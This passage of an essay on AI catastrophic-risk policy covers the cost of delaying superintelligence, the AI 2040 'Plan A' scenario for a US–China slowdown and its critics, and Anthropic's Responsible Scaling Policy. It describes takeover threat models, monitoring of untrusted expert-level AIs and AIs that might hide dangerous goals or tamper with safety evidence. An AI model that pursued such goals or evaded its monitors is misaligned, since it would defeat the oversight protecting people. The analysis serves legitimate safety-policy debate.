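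Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, applied this idea to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measures that would help under many assumptions, because experts disagree deeply about the risks. These measures include reporting accidents and strengthening defenses outside the AI model, such as email filters that can catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them. They also warn that confining powerful AI to a few organizations would create single points of failure.

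For many dangers this is good advice. A committee writing safety requirements for AI in 2015 would probably have had in mind systems that learned to play games, and might have missed most of the ways language models go wrong.

But muddling through requires that people survive to adjust the policy. Yehezkel Dror, one of Lindblom's early critics, argued that small steps are adequate only when existing policies are fairly satisfactory and the problem doesn't change much. An AI system that could take control of the world and keep it would violate both conditions. Nielsen worries more broadly about what he calls "recipes for ruin," simple, cheap instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but he doubts that this is much comfort, since the possibility of nuclear weapons was also hard to foresee. For example, Admiral William Leahy, who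 had taught physics and chemistry, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off.

Nielsen's account partly supports resilience, because whether a recipe is ruinous depends on what defenses exist. A missile is less dangerous to a country that has a shield. But he thinks there may also be recipes that no defense could stop, and then the only protection would be to avoid the research that leads to them. He admits this is an intuition, and suspects that physicists and chemists share it more often than economists do because they have a better sense of what the physical world might allow.

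The dispute is mostly about AI rather than about how to make policy. Wildavsky allowed for prevention in some cases, and few people who fear superintelligence object to email providers learning by trial and error. The two sides disagree about whether AI development could involve a fatal mistake, and whether smaller mistakes would give enough warning of it. Restraint can also proceed in small steps. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject only for himself, argued in a 2026 essay that people should not expect a single pause to solve the problem. He would prefer rules that apply again at each new level of AI ability, so that developers could go ahead whenever they met the standard for the next level.

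### What waiting costs

Carlsmith makes a version of the competence argument. He thinks a wiser and more coordinated civilization would hold back advanced AI for at least several years while it learned how to make superintelligence safe. But he thinks waiting would have downsides even for that civilization. People would keep dying of diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure, and humanity would still face the risk of nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

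Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence considers only the interests of people now alive. According to Carlsmith, Bostrom finds that they should generally accept a delay of a few years at most, even if the initial danger is very high. The acceptable delay depends mainly on how fast the danger falls.

A simplified version shows the reasoning. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would let people live so long that the ordinary years before it hardly count. Let p be the risk of catastrophe if developers launch it now, p′ the risk if they wait another year, and d a person's chance of dying from something else during that year. Launching now gives the person a 1 − p chance of the long life. Waiting gives (1 − d)(1 − p′), since she has to survive the year as well as the launch. Waiting is therefore better if

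p − p′ > d(1 − p′).

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so Carlsmith sets d at 0.75 percent. Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left and uses 2.5 percent, which Carlsmith thinks is too high. For humanity as a whole, Carlsmith uses the annual chance that something other than AI ends or permanently ruins civilization, which he puts at about 0.1 percent. If the present risk from AI is 20 percent, waiting another year is worthwhile for existing people if it lowers that risk by about 0.6 percentage points on Carlsmith's figure, or about 2 points on Bostrom's. For humanity's survival, waiting is worthwhile even if it lowers the risk by slightly less than a tenth of a point.

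The table gives the best number of whole years to wait, on the invented assumption that safety research halves the risk every two years.

| Risk from AI at the start | Existing people, d = 2.5% | Existing people, d = 0.75% | Humanity's survival, d = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 20% | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 80% | 7 | 10 | 16 |

How much people lose by waiting depends heavily on the estimated risk of the launch. Someone who dies during the delay loses only a chance of a very long life, and she loses little if the launch would probably have killed her anyway. A person who puts the danger at 2 percent can reasonably regard a long pause as a disaster for the sick, but at 80 percent the same pause would seem well worth it. People who care about future generations should usually wait longer than people who care only about those now alive.

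The calculation is also a problem for anyone who sets a very strict requirement. If the risk starts at 20 percent, humanity does best to launch after 12 years, when the risk is still about 0.3 percent, some 300,000 times Russell's looser limit. Carlsmith criticizes campaigners who would wait for a formal proof of safety, or for an overwhelming consensus, without asking how fast the risk is falling or what else might go wrong in the meantime. But he also finds his own model odd in one respect, because a civilization wise enough to coordinate a pause would presumably deal with nuclear weapons and pandemics better than we do. If it cut those dangers to a tenth, it would do best to wait 19 years.

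### How restraint can concentrate power

A national regulator can stop a dangerous AI project without running one itself, just as the FAA certifies aircraft without building any. Carlsmith thinks such rules could work fairly well within a country, but he sees a problem between countries because no neutral authority exists. Suppose the United States wants an international body to approve its next model. The body would need to see the safety case, which may contain the project's most valuable secrets, and American officials would assume that its Chinese staff would pass them on. The countries could avoid this by sharing everything or merging their projects, or one country could become strong enough to impose the rules on the rest. The last two options would concentrate a great deal of power.

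Inspectors would also have trouble stopping research. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. He expects progress to be slower during a pause. But making sure that nobody anywhere was working on algorithms would require surveillance much more frightening than counting chips. He also worries that democracies would give up their lead to authoritarian governments, which might then keep power permanently.

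A civilization whose people could trust whoever was in charge would not need to fear a global monopoly on advanced AI. We lack that trust, so how much restraint we should accept depends on how large the danger from AI is. Suppose a monopoly carried a 5 percent risk of permanent dictatorship, and that this would be as bad as extinction. The monopoly would be worth having if it cut the risk of extinction from 20 percent to 10, but not if it cut it from 4 percent to 2. Without a monopoly, the race to build advanced AI might also end with one company or government in control, so a fair comparison has to subtract that risk from the 5 percent.

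Carlsmith supports serious efforts at restraint, and thinks limits on computing could probably hold for at least a few years. He accepts that the disadvantages of every available form of restraint might outweigh the benefits, even if AI remained a substantial danger. But he thinks opponents often avoid the hardest case, in which humanity can survive only by slowing down. He thinks that ruling out slowing down would then amount to saying "our plan is to die".

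### The logistic success curve

Realists usually think partial progress is worth having. If a treaty is out of reach, they would settle for better security or a law requiring companies to report accidents. Some pessimists about AI regard such measures as nearly worthless because they believe in the logistic success curve, which Yudkowsky described in 2017.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Their natural logarithm is called the log-odds, and if x is the log-odds, the chance of success is

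1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

In Yudkowsky's picture, good work adds to x. Each one-unit gain multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but how much it raises the chance of success depends on the starting value of x.

| Chance of success before | Chance after a gain of one unit | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.17 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 95% | 98% | 3 |

Someone who starts at 0.1 percent needs about seven units to reach an even chance. The first three bring the chance to only 2 percent, and the seventh adds more than the first five together.

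A pessimist still has reason to accept a small improvement. A unit gained now brings the steep part of the curve closer, and for 8 billion people even 0.17 percentage points comes to about 14 million lives on average. The two sides disagree when they have to choose between a small improvement and a long shot at a large one. Suppose campaigners can have a modest law that is certain to add one unit, or can spend the same effort on a treaty that would add seven units but has only a 10 percent chance of passing. A pessimist who starts at 0.1 percent gets 0.27 percent from the law and about 5 percent from the treaty campaign, so he should hold out for the treaty. Somebody who starts at 50 percent gets 73 percent from the law and 55 percent from the campaign, so she should take the law. With these numbers, the treaty is the better choice below a starting chance of about 6 percent, and the law is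 better above it. Each may think the other is being foolish about politics, even though they agree on what both measures would do and how likely the treaty is to pass.

The curve doesn't show where humanity stands on it. Any probability can be expressed as log-odds, so the mathematics is compatible with both Karnofsky's even odds and Yudkowsky's pessimism. Pessimists still have to argue that the chance is tiny and that the treaty would add so much.

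Optimists can misuse the curve too. Suppose someone puts humanity's chance at 50 percent because she can't tell whether alignment is easy, which would make the chance 99.9 percent, or hard, which would make it 0.1 percent. One more unit hardly matters in either case, so her overall estimate rises from 50 percent to about 50.1, not to 73. Modest improvements help most if the problem is moderately hard, and a person who favors them should be able to say why she thinks it is.

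### Whether political will is fixed

All of these calculations take political will as an input. In January 2020, an adviser listing what Western governments could realistically do against a new virus would probably have left out most of what they had done by April. By then, governments had told billions of people to stay at home, and the United States Senate had voted 96 to 0 for a relief package of about $2 trillion, which added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. An accurate reading of January's politics would have led the adviser to badly underestimate what was feasible that year.

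Carlsmith expects attitudes to AI to change as it affects more people's lives and evidence of its dangers accumulates. To show how much effort is possible, he borrows Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilized between 60 and 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. Williamson also thought that wars, collapses and financial crises can open the way to broad reform, but that such moments are rare and societies often waste them, partly because they understand institutions so poorly.

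Covid is weaker evidence that stating a standard can create the will to meet it. Experts had told governments for years what a competent country would do to prepare for a pandemic, and most governments did little. The British government did change course in March 2020, soon after researchers at Imperial College London predicted hundreds of thousands of deaths, but Italian hospitals were already overflowing. Frightening events seem to have moved governments more than expert warnings did. If the first unmistakable evidence of danger from AI is a takeover, it will come too late for governments to respond.

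Advance planning mattered more once the political will existed. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, South Korea changed its law so that officials could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. In early February 2020 it approved a private company's Covid test, while the United States lost weeks to a faulty government test. A requirement that no legislature would pass today can still be useful if someone works out the details before a crisis makes it popular.

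What people say about political will can also affect it. Carlsmith imagines two rival countries, each of which expects a 50 percent risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. A government that expects its rival to rush has a reason to rush as well. If it expects the rival to hold back, it may well prefer to hold back too, because rushing would raise the risk from 10 percent to 50. Each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would do better to rush whatever the other did. So a president who keeps saying that China will never agree to a halt makes a halt less likely. A government that publicly states the standard, and its own willingness to meet it, may make a halt more likely. Such statements won't work on a leader who doesn't believe in the danger.

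Karnofsky's case for Anthropic's new policy in 2026 relies partly on political will being weak. A company can reasonably plan around what governments are likely to do, but it is less reasonable to treat the public mood as fixed if the company's own statements help to form it.

Political will can also disappear. By the end of 2021, about half of the American states had passed laws limiting health officials' emergency powers, and Congress never provided most of the $65 billion the White House wanted to prepare for the next pandemic. The extra $600 a week in unemployment benefits lasted about four months. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose might have to last for decades.

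## A competent response written out in detail, the AI 2040 scenario

People who appeal to a competent civilization seldom describe what it would do in any given year. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, did so at length in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and use the time to make it safe. *AI 2040* calls this course Plan A and describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, was about an AI race that ended in extinction or in a few people holding power permanently. Thomas Larsen, *AI 2040*'s lead author, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wants the change to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

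### The steps of Plan A

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the text, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the late 2020s an American president proposes joint regulation of AI to China, and China agrees. The two governments then proceed roughly as follows:

1. They take control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make.
2. They trace the chips that already exist. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The authors estimate that inspectors would find 98.5 percent.
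3. They move the chips into licensed data centers, where each country's auditors can see what the other is doing.
4. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a ceiling on ability, which both governments raise at the same rate.
5. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts, and put enormous numbers of these AIs to work on alignment.
6. Around 2040, once they are very sure that the AIs are aligned, they give them the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons. People still make ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

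Companies would also have to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, but not their customers' conversations or the finished models. AI 2040 calls this total research transparency. Outsiders could check whether a company was doing something dangerous or giving its AIs secret loyalties, and companies would have less reason to race for a discovery that their rivals could copy immediately.

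Plan A lets researchers publish freely, which some people who fear superintelligence dislike. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that free publication has let AI advance so quickly, and that somebody might publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. One of the authors replied that restricting communication between researchers would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Plan A also tries to get most of its progress from additional chips, because governments can count chips but can't make people forget an algorithm.

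AI 2040 does not assume that the expert-level AIs of the 2030s will be trustworthy. It relies mainly on secure data centers and on constant monitoring by people and by other companies' AIs. Alexander says these safeguards would fail against a superintelligence, and gives that as the reason for stopping before anyone builds one.

Even with the slowdown, life in the scenario changes quickly, and the competent response does not preserve ordinary working life. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarize an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the head of the project, the economy in the scenario grows by about 85 percent a year by 2033, and only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2037. The government supports everyone else with a dividend.

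### One competent country

Alexander acknowledges that the scenario is idealized in that America "makes only good choices", while everyone else behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when that would benefit them. The scenario gives one country better judgment and more political will. It doesn't give anyone a better science of alignment at the start or assume that other countries will comply. The competent people also take over in the middle of a race, too late to prevent it.

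These choices explain much of the plan. Honest governments would need neither the inspections nor the hurry. Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting much longer than a decade or two, and most of them come from other people's faults:

- The deal might fall apart. The main nuclear arms treaties between America and Russia lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.
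- China might hide the missing 1.5 percent of its chips and use them for a secret project. The authors calculate that it would need somewhat more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so people might eventually train a dangerous AI on equipment that a university could own.
- Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers continue in the meantime.

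The date 2040 is poor evidence of how long alignment takes. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that human researchers working alone would probably need more than a decade. He thinks ten years might be enough only because a billion AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could do most of the work. Alexander adds that once the AIs have taken charge of the most dangerous decisions, human distrust could no longer make the deal collapse, and the AIs could spend until 2100 making sure superintelligence was safe if they thought they needed that long.

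AI 2040 puts the chance that the deal dissolves or becomes significantly weaker before 2040 at about 50 percent, and the chance that a secret project builds AI better than the top human experts by then, without anyone noticing, at about 10 percent. If the deal were equally likely to fail in each of its ten years, a 50 percent chance of failure would mean about 7 percent a year. At that rate, it would have a 25 percent chance of lasting 20 years and about a 12 percent chance of lasting 30. A constant rate is a simplification, since a deal that has survived its first few years might become sturdier. But anyone who accepts a roughly constant rate has a strong reason not to plan on a 30-year pause.

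Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment by 2040. That is the right rule for someone worried about alignment, but it means relying on the deal for longer than the authors expect it to last.

They also report that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. That is 15 million times the looser limit that Stuart Russell proposed for extinction. The most detailed account of a competent response therefore does not meet the requirement that many people imagine a competent civilization would set. Kokotajlo recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

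### A recommendation in the form of a story

Richard Ngo, who helped critique and improve the scenario during drafting, calls it an optimistic forecast. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi's long survey of the arguments, describes Ngo's complaint that readers can't easily tell which events the authors want and which ones they included to be realistic. Ngo would prefer people to hand power to AIs much more slowly, and so, according to Zvi, would the authors. A reader who sees the handover in a document called a recommendation could easily conclude that the authors consider 2040 the ideal date for it.

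The reason for choosing 2040 matters to anyone using the scenario as evidence for premise 1. The date is part of a standard if the authors chose it because a wise government would, but if they chose it because the deal might not last any longer, it is a forecast of how unwise governments will behave, and a better forecast could change it. Ngo suggested removing the later dates. Zvi disagreed, because critics would then complain that the plan had no dates.

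Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, went further, writing that it's "not very hard to design a scenario that implicitly favours a particular outcome" and that a lot of detail can make a story seem more coherent than it is. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that writing a coherent scenario is very difficult. The authors often had an idea that seemed good, found that it conflicted with another part of the plan, and had to choose between them. But they wished they had separated description from recommendation more clearly, and pointed to a supplement on their assumptions that tries to do so.

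Their reply is partly right. Vague wording can hide a contradiction in a one-sentence appeal to a competent civilization, but not in a plan that has to specify where the chips will be in 2033 and who will inspect them. But checking for consistency only rules out plans that contradict themselves. Someone who expected AI to progress slowly could probably write an equally consistent story in which Plan A was an expensive mistake. Krier mostly doubts the scenario's assumptions. He does not expect the economy to grow by 50 percent in 2032, and he thinks AI 2040 piles one disputed assumption on another and then recommends drastic measures based on them.

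Krier also defends muddling through. He prefers strategies that leave a government many options, and he compares a step-by-step plan for all of AI to central planning. He says that if people had paused at GPT-2, an early language model, they would know much less about AI now. The authors answered that they would pause only after building about the most capable models that people could control. They think Plan A gives people ten years to muddle through, whereas a race gives them a few months. That seems a fair answer to the GPT-2 example, but their case seems less convincing on government power. Krier worries that officials could abuse the means of inspecting data centers. The authors think the American government could already do most of what he fears, and that publishing the research would let the public watch the officials too. Later, one of them conceded that Plan A would involve governments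 in AI more than they are now, and that this is a real disadvantage if you expect them to do it badly.

Many other critics do not expect superintelligence soon. Zvi, who does, says they should oppose Plan A, since it would impose large costs to prevent something they don't think will happen. A competent civilization would presumably want to know which side was right before signing the deal, and the scenario cannot settle that because it assumes the answer.

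### Whether China and America would agree

AI 2040 puts a lot of effort into explaining why China would agree, because its rules did not allow China to agree out of wisdom. Alexander says that Chinese leaders would share American leaders' worries about losing control and social disruption, and that they would also be losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement for them. Krier thought this amounted to saying that China will like the plan because it fixes everything. The authors replied that the present course is terrible for China, and that its leaders will realize this as American AI improves.

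Some readers thought that China would accept equality with America but not a deal that kept it behind, and that America would insist on staying ahead. In the scenario, America gives up much of its lead. Before the deal, it has about 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and China has 8 percent. By 2040 America has 35 percent and China has 20, so America's lead shrinks from tenfold to less than twofold. China would also be able to read everything that American companies had discovered. Making the deal more attractive to China makes it harder to explain why an American president would offer it. The authors explain the offer by saying that this president is wise and is frightened of what American AIs might do.

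China might also agree and then cheat. AI 2040 argues that cheating would not be worthwhile, because a secret project would have less than a 10 percent chance of winning. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog replied that China might sign just to slow America down, and could then run a secret project at little extra risk. This is a good objection to an argument that counts only winning as a benefit, but it is weaker if American inspectors would probably catch the project and end the deal, because China would then lose the advantage it gained by signing.

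The idealized country may be the less believable of the two. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that private companies own the American laboratories, Congress controls the money, courts hear property claims and the Senate must consent to treaties. He writes that "an election mandate is not an administrative apparatus". A president could make only good choices and still lose a vote in the Senate. For the country to act wisely, the authors have to idealize several hundred other people as well as the president.

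Kokotajlo has since changed the order of the steps. He told Rodriguez that America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese companies make much of their progress by following American ones, so he expects a slower America to slow China as well. A president could then start without China's consent, but would still need support at home and would lose the assurance that China is slowing down at the same time.

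Kokotajlo responds to people who think rivals can't cooperate by citing the alliance between America and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. Their officials planned the war together continually, even while Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the atomic bomb project. However, the two countries had a common enemy that had already attacked them both.

### If the deal breaks

Tom Davidson commented on a draft and is broadly sympathetic to the plan. His main worry, described in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, is what happens if the plan fails. He imagines people who stop a fire at the gates of their city and then build huge structures out of dry wood to study it.

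The fire is an intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI, the improved AIs do so even faster, and people lose the ability to keep up. Plan A holds back improvements in software but lets companies keep adding chips. Computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The authors estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke, the explosion would therefore be faster by a factor of

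5 × 5 = 25 in 2033, and 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 in 2040.

An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

How much the chance of collapse matters depends on how dangerous the race would be without a deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the deal has an even chance of lasting, and that the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent if it lasts and 60 percent if it breaks. The total risk is then 32.5 percent. Someone who puts the risk of an ordinary race at 70 percent should be eager to sign, but someone who puts it at 10 percent should expect the deal to more than triple the risk. Researchers would know more about alignment if the deal collapsed late rather than early, but they might have very little time to use what they knew.

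The authors' estimates are also hard to reconcile. If half of such deals fail before 2040 and only 15 percent end in catastrophe, then at most 30 percent of the failures can be catastrophic. Yet Kokotajlo thinks that under present conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on us. He may expect most failures to be mild, since the 50 percent includes deals that only weaken, or his 15 percent may apply to a deal that holds.

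AI 2040 anticipates this problem. It proposes that each country put its new data centers where the other could destroy them, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. This is meant to ensure that a broken deal would leave the world roughly where it was before. AI 2040 calls the arrangement mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

Davidson doubts that the threat would work. Under the nuclear doctrine, fear of retaliation holds each side back. The same fear would give China a reason to do nothing if America broke the deal, because America would respond to an attack on its data centers by destroying China's. By the late 2030s the data centers, and the factories and robots that could replace them, would make up most of the economy. A Chinese leader, perhaps not the one who signed the deal, would have to decide within days that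 an intelligence explosion was worse than losing all this. A comment under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but there is no such clear sign of a breach of an AI deal. Governments might have to wait for a panel of experts who often disagree to agree that one had happened.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research and one of the scenario's six authors, expects Plan A to tolerate a lot of clumsy execution. In remarks quoted by Zvi, he says that inspections and openness would achieve quite a lot by themselves, and that a poorly executed version could develop into a better one. Davidson's objection is an example of the theory of second best, because he thinks adding chips helps if the deal lasts but does harm if it is temporary. Both could be right if governments started with inspections and openness and delayed the rapid growth in chips until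 they had good reason to trust the deal.

Davidson proposes something similar. He would freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that a large model that reasons in plain language is probably easier to supervise than a smaller, more ingenious one. But a government can add chips later more easily than it can remove them, since removing them would mean destroying something very valuable. He leans toward starting with software for that reason, though he isn't sure it is safer.

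### Other plans that competent people might choose

The year before, Greenblatt (2025) had ranked several plans by the political will they need in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, with a Plan E for when there is even less political will than in Plan D. The scenario kept most of the letters, changed some of the plans' contents and added a Plan S, for shutdown.

| Plan | Greenblatt in 2025 | The scenario in 2026 |
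|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation, with about ten years for safety work | A deal with China to slow down |
| B | The American government secures a lead of one to three years | America sabotages rival projects to gain time |
| C | The leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on safety | Much the same |
| D | A small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power | A race to superintelligence |
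| S | Not included | All countries stop developing more advanced AI |

Greenblatt ranks the plans by political will, not by the competence of the people carrying them out. The small team in Plan D might be cleverer and more conscientious than anyone in Plan A's government, but it does less because nobody else will help. The answer to "What would competent people do?" therefore depends on how much political will there is, and a speaker who doesn't specify this for the imagined civilization could mean any of these plans.

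People also disagree when they imagine the same amount of competence. Nate Soares of MIRI calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but prefers a shutdown like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. He expects people working with AIs on alignment to arrive at wrong answers, and then to push ahead when they should give up. He could imagine humanity surviving the scenario's Plan A if it was "especially competent and especially lucky", and noticed the warning signs in time to switch to a shutdown.

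The authors don't dismiss him, and one of them wrote that a shutdown "might even be better than Plan A". They fear that a shutdown would be hard to win support for and wouldn't last, partly because it would offer people little of the new wealth. *Executive summary*, by hardlyworking1, quotes them as saying that the choice might depend on how optimistic you are about a US–China deal and on your assessment of alignment. Two equally competent people could therefore choose differently. Someone who expects the deal to hold for 50 years and alignment to take 40 should want a shutdown. Plan A is better if the deal would hold for 15 years and alignment would take 10 with the help of expert-level AIs.

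One supporter of a shutdown proposed using the extra decades to make people more intelligent, perhaps through genetics, and leaving the decision about superintelligence to them. This amounts to becoming the competent civilization before asking what it would do. One of the scenario's authors replied that enhancing most of humanity would probably take more than 60 years, and that a few brilliant people might just build superintelligence faster. The supporter thought most of the enhanced people would want to stop them.

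These people agree on much more than the public does. They nearly all expect superintelligence fairly soon, think the present race is reckless and want governments to keep track of chips. Their remaining disagreement is telling because they have already settled most of the questions that divide other people. Plan A asks critics to judge it against real alternatives, not against a "hazy but pleasant fantasy", a phrase quoted in *What Plan A Cannot Verify*. Harold Demsetz would have approved of that standard, but he might have questioned whether a country that makes only good choices is a real alternative.

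## How Anthropic separated its recommended standard from its own plan

Anthropic, where Karnofsky works, makes the Claude models and publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy on how it manages the risk of catastrophe. Since February 2026 the policy has contained a demanding standard for the whole AI industry and a separate, easier plan for Anthropic. The company recommends the standard but does not promise to meet it alone. Few organizations distinguish so openly between what they think should be done and what they will do. Karnofsky expected the change to upset people.

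### The promise of 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards at each higher level of AI ability, much as biologists handle more dangerous germs in more secure laboratories. As the research institute GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included the promise, committing the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

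This worked fairly well for biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. It hadn't shown that the model could do this, but it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, including programs that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic could do this alone and still sell the model.

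Automated AI research was a harder case. The policy had a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later.

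### The two columns

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists in one column what the company plans to do at each threshold, regardless of what its competitors do. A second column recommends what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low". Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because the risk depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

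Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. The table compares the two columns of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) for AI that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| Concern | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
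| Misuse and theft | Run ambitious security research projects, and become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them | Show that even a team backed by a powerful state would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing a model |
| Malicious employees | Log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behavior | Show that nobody inside the company, including the chief executive, could get significant help with causing a catastrophe |
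| AI with dangerous aims | Test Claude's behavior systematically, partly by studying its internal workings | Show that models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves, allowing for the possibility that AI has tampered with the evidence |
| Outside checks | Publish reports on risk, with at least one independent review | Ideally, let third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough |

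The plan is mostly a list of activities, while the standard describes results. Anthropic could therefore carry out its whole plan and still have a model that a foreign government could steal. But outsiders can check activities much more easily than results. Nobody could report definitely that no government was able to steal a model. In contrast, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by October 2026 the company had an automated system that found ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the participants in its bounty program.

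The standard also becomes easier to meet as the world becomes more cooperative, because its security requirement depends on the strongest attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Developers inside such a regime would not have to guard against theft by one another, so a more competent civilization could meet Anthropic's standard with weaker security.

Anthropic counts the threshold for automated research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company sees the pace of AI progress double, or expects it to, probably because of automation and in a way that seems likely to speed up progress further. Doubling the pace means making two years' ordinary progress in one. Suppose developers ordinarily triple both the amount of computing they use and the efficiency with which they use it each year,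 which makes their training 9 times as effective. Two such years make it 81 times as effective, so the pace has doubled if they achieve that gain in one year.

Anthropic clarified this definition in April and changed it again in July. Under the July wording, progress has to be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help. Suppose a shortage of chips would have cut the yearly gain from 9-fold to 3-fold, but AI tools keep it at 9-fold. A 9-fold gain equals two successive 3-fold gains, so AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count because it wants to detect progress that feeds on itself, which is a sensible reason. Still, a company that rewrites a threshold as it approaches it will make people suspicious,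 even if every change is an improvement.

### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy commits Anthropic to more in three situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has developed or is about to develop a model above the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay for as long as this takes, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
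- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.
- **One competitor finds a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result, but won't necessarily delay.

A company that is ahead and keeps the promise to delay loses at most its lead, and the race calculation also favored a short pause by a leader. But the appendix contains no promise to delay when several companies are level and at least one is careless, which is probably the situation people worry about most. For cases the appendix does not cover, Anthropic writes only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

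The promise to match careful competitors is also weaker than it looks, because a single careless company releases Anthropic from it. Suppose there are five competitors, each with an independent 80 percent chance of being able to make a strong safety argument. The chance that all five can is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Even then, Anthropic would need strong evidence about companies that keep much of their work secret. If every company made only this promise, each could wait for the others to prove themselves first. Anthropic responds that it intends to demonstrate its own precautions in a way that others can check.

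### Karnofsky's defense

In 2023 Karnofsky recommended responsible scaling policies under which companies committed to pausing. He defended the new version of Anthropic's policy when it came out, speaking for himself and not for the company. His main reason, also given in the policy, was that a careful developer that paused alone would let less careful ones take the lead. This argument depends on the same estimates as the race calculation. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

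Karnofsky also pointed to the wide gap between failing to show that a risk is low and showing that it is high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company must show that its model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Its best tests show only that the chance is below 1 in 50, and nothing suggests that the model is dangerous. The company has failed to meet its own standard, even though the model may be harmless. Under a strict policy it has to stop, while its competitors, whose models may be no better understood, can continue. It would also struggle to persuade a government to stop everyone else, since it has no evidence of danger.

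Drug companies are in this gap all the time, and few people think it absurd that the FDA makes them wait. But the FDA can hold every company to the same rule. The gap is therefore a good reason for one company not to hold itself alone to a strict standard, but a much weaker reason for governments not to impose one on every company. Anthropic seems to agree, since it thinks the best way to apply its recommendations would be through third parties that oversee every leading developer.

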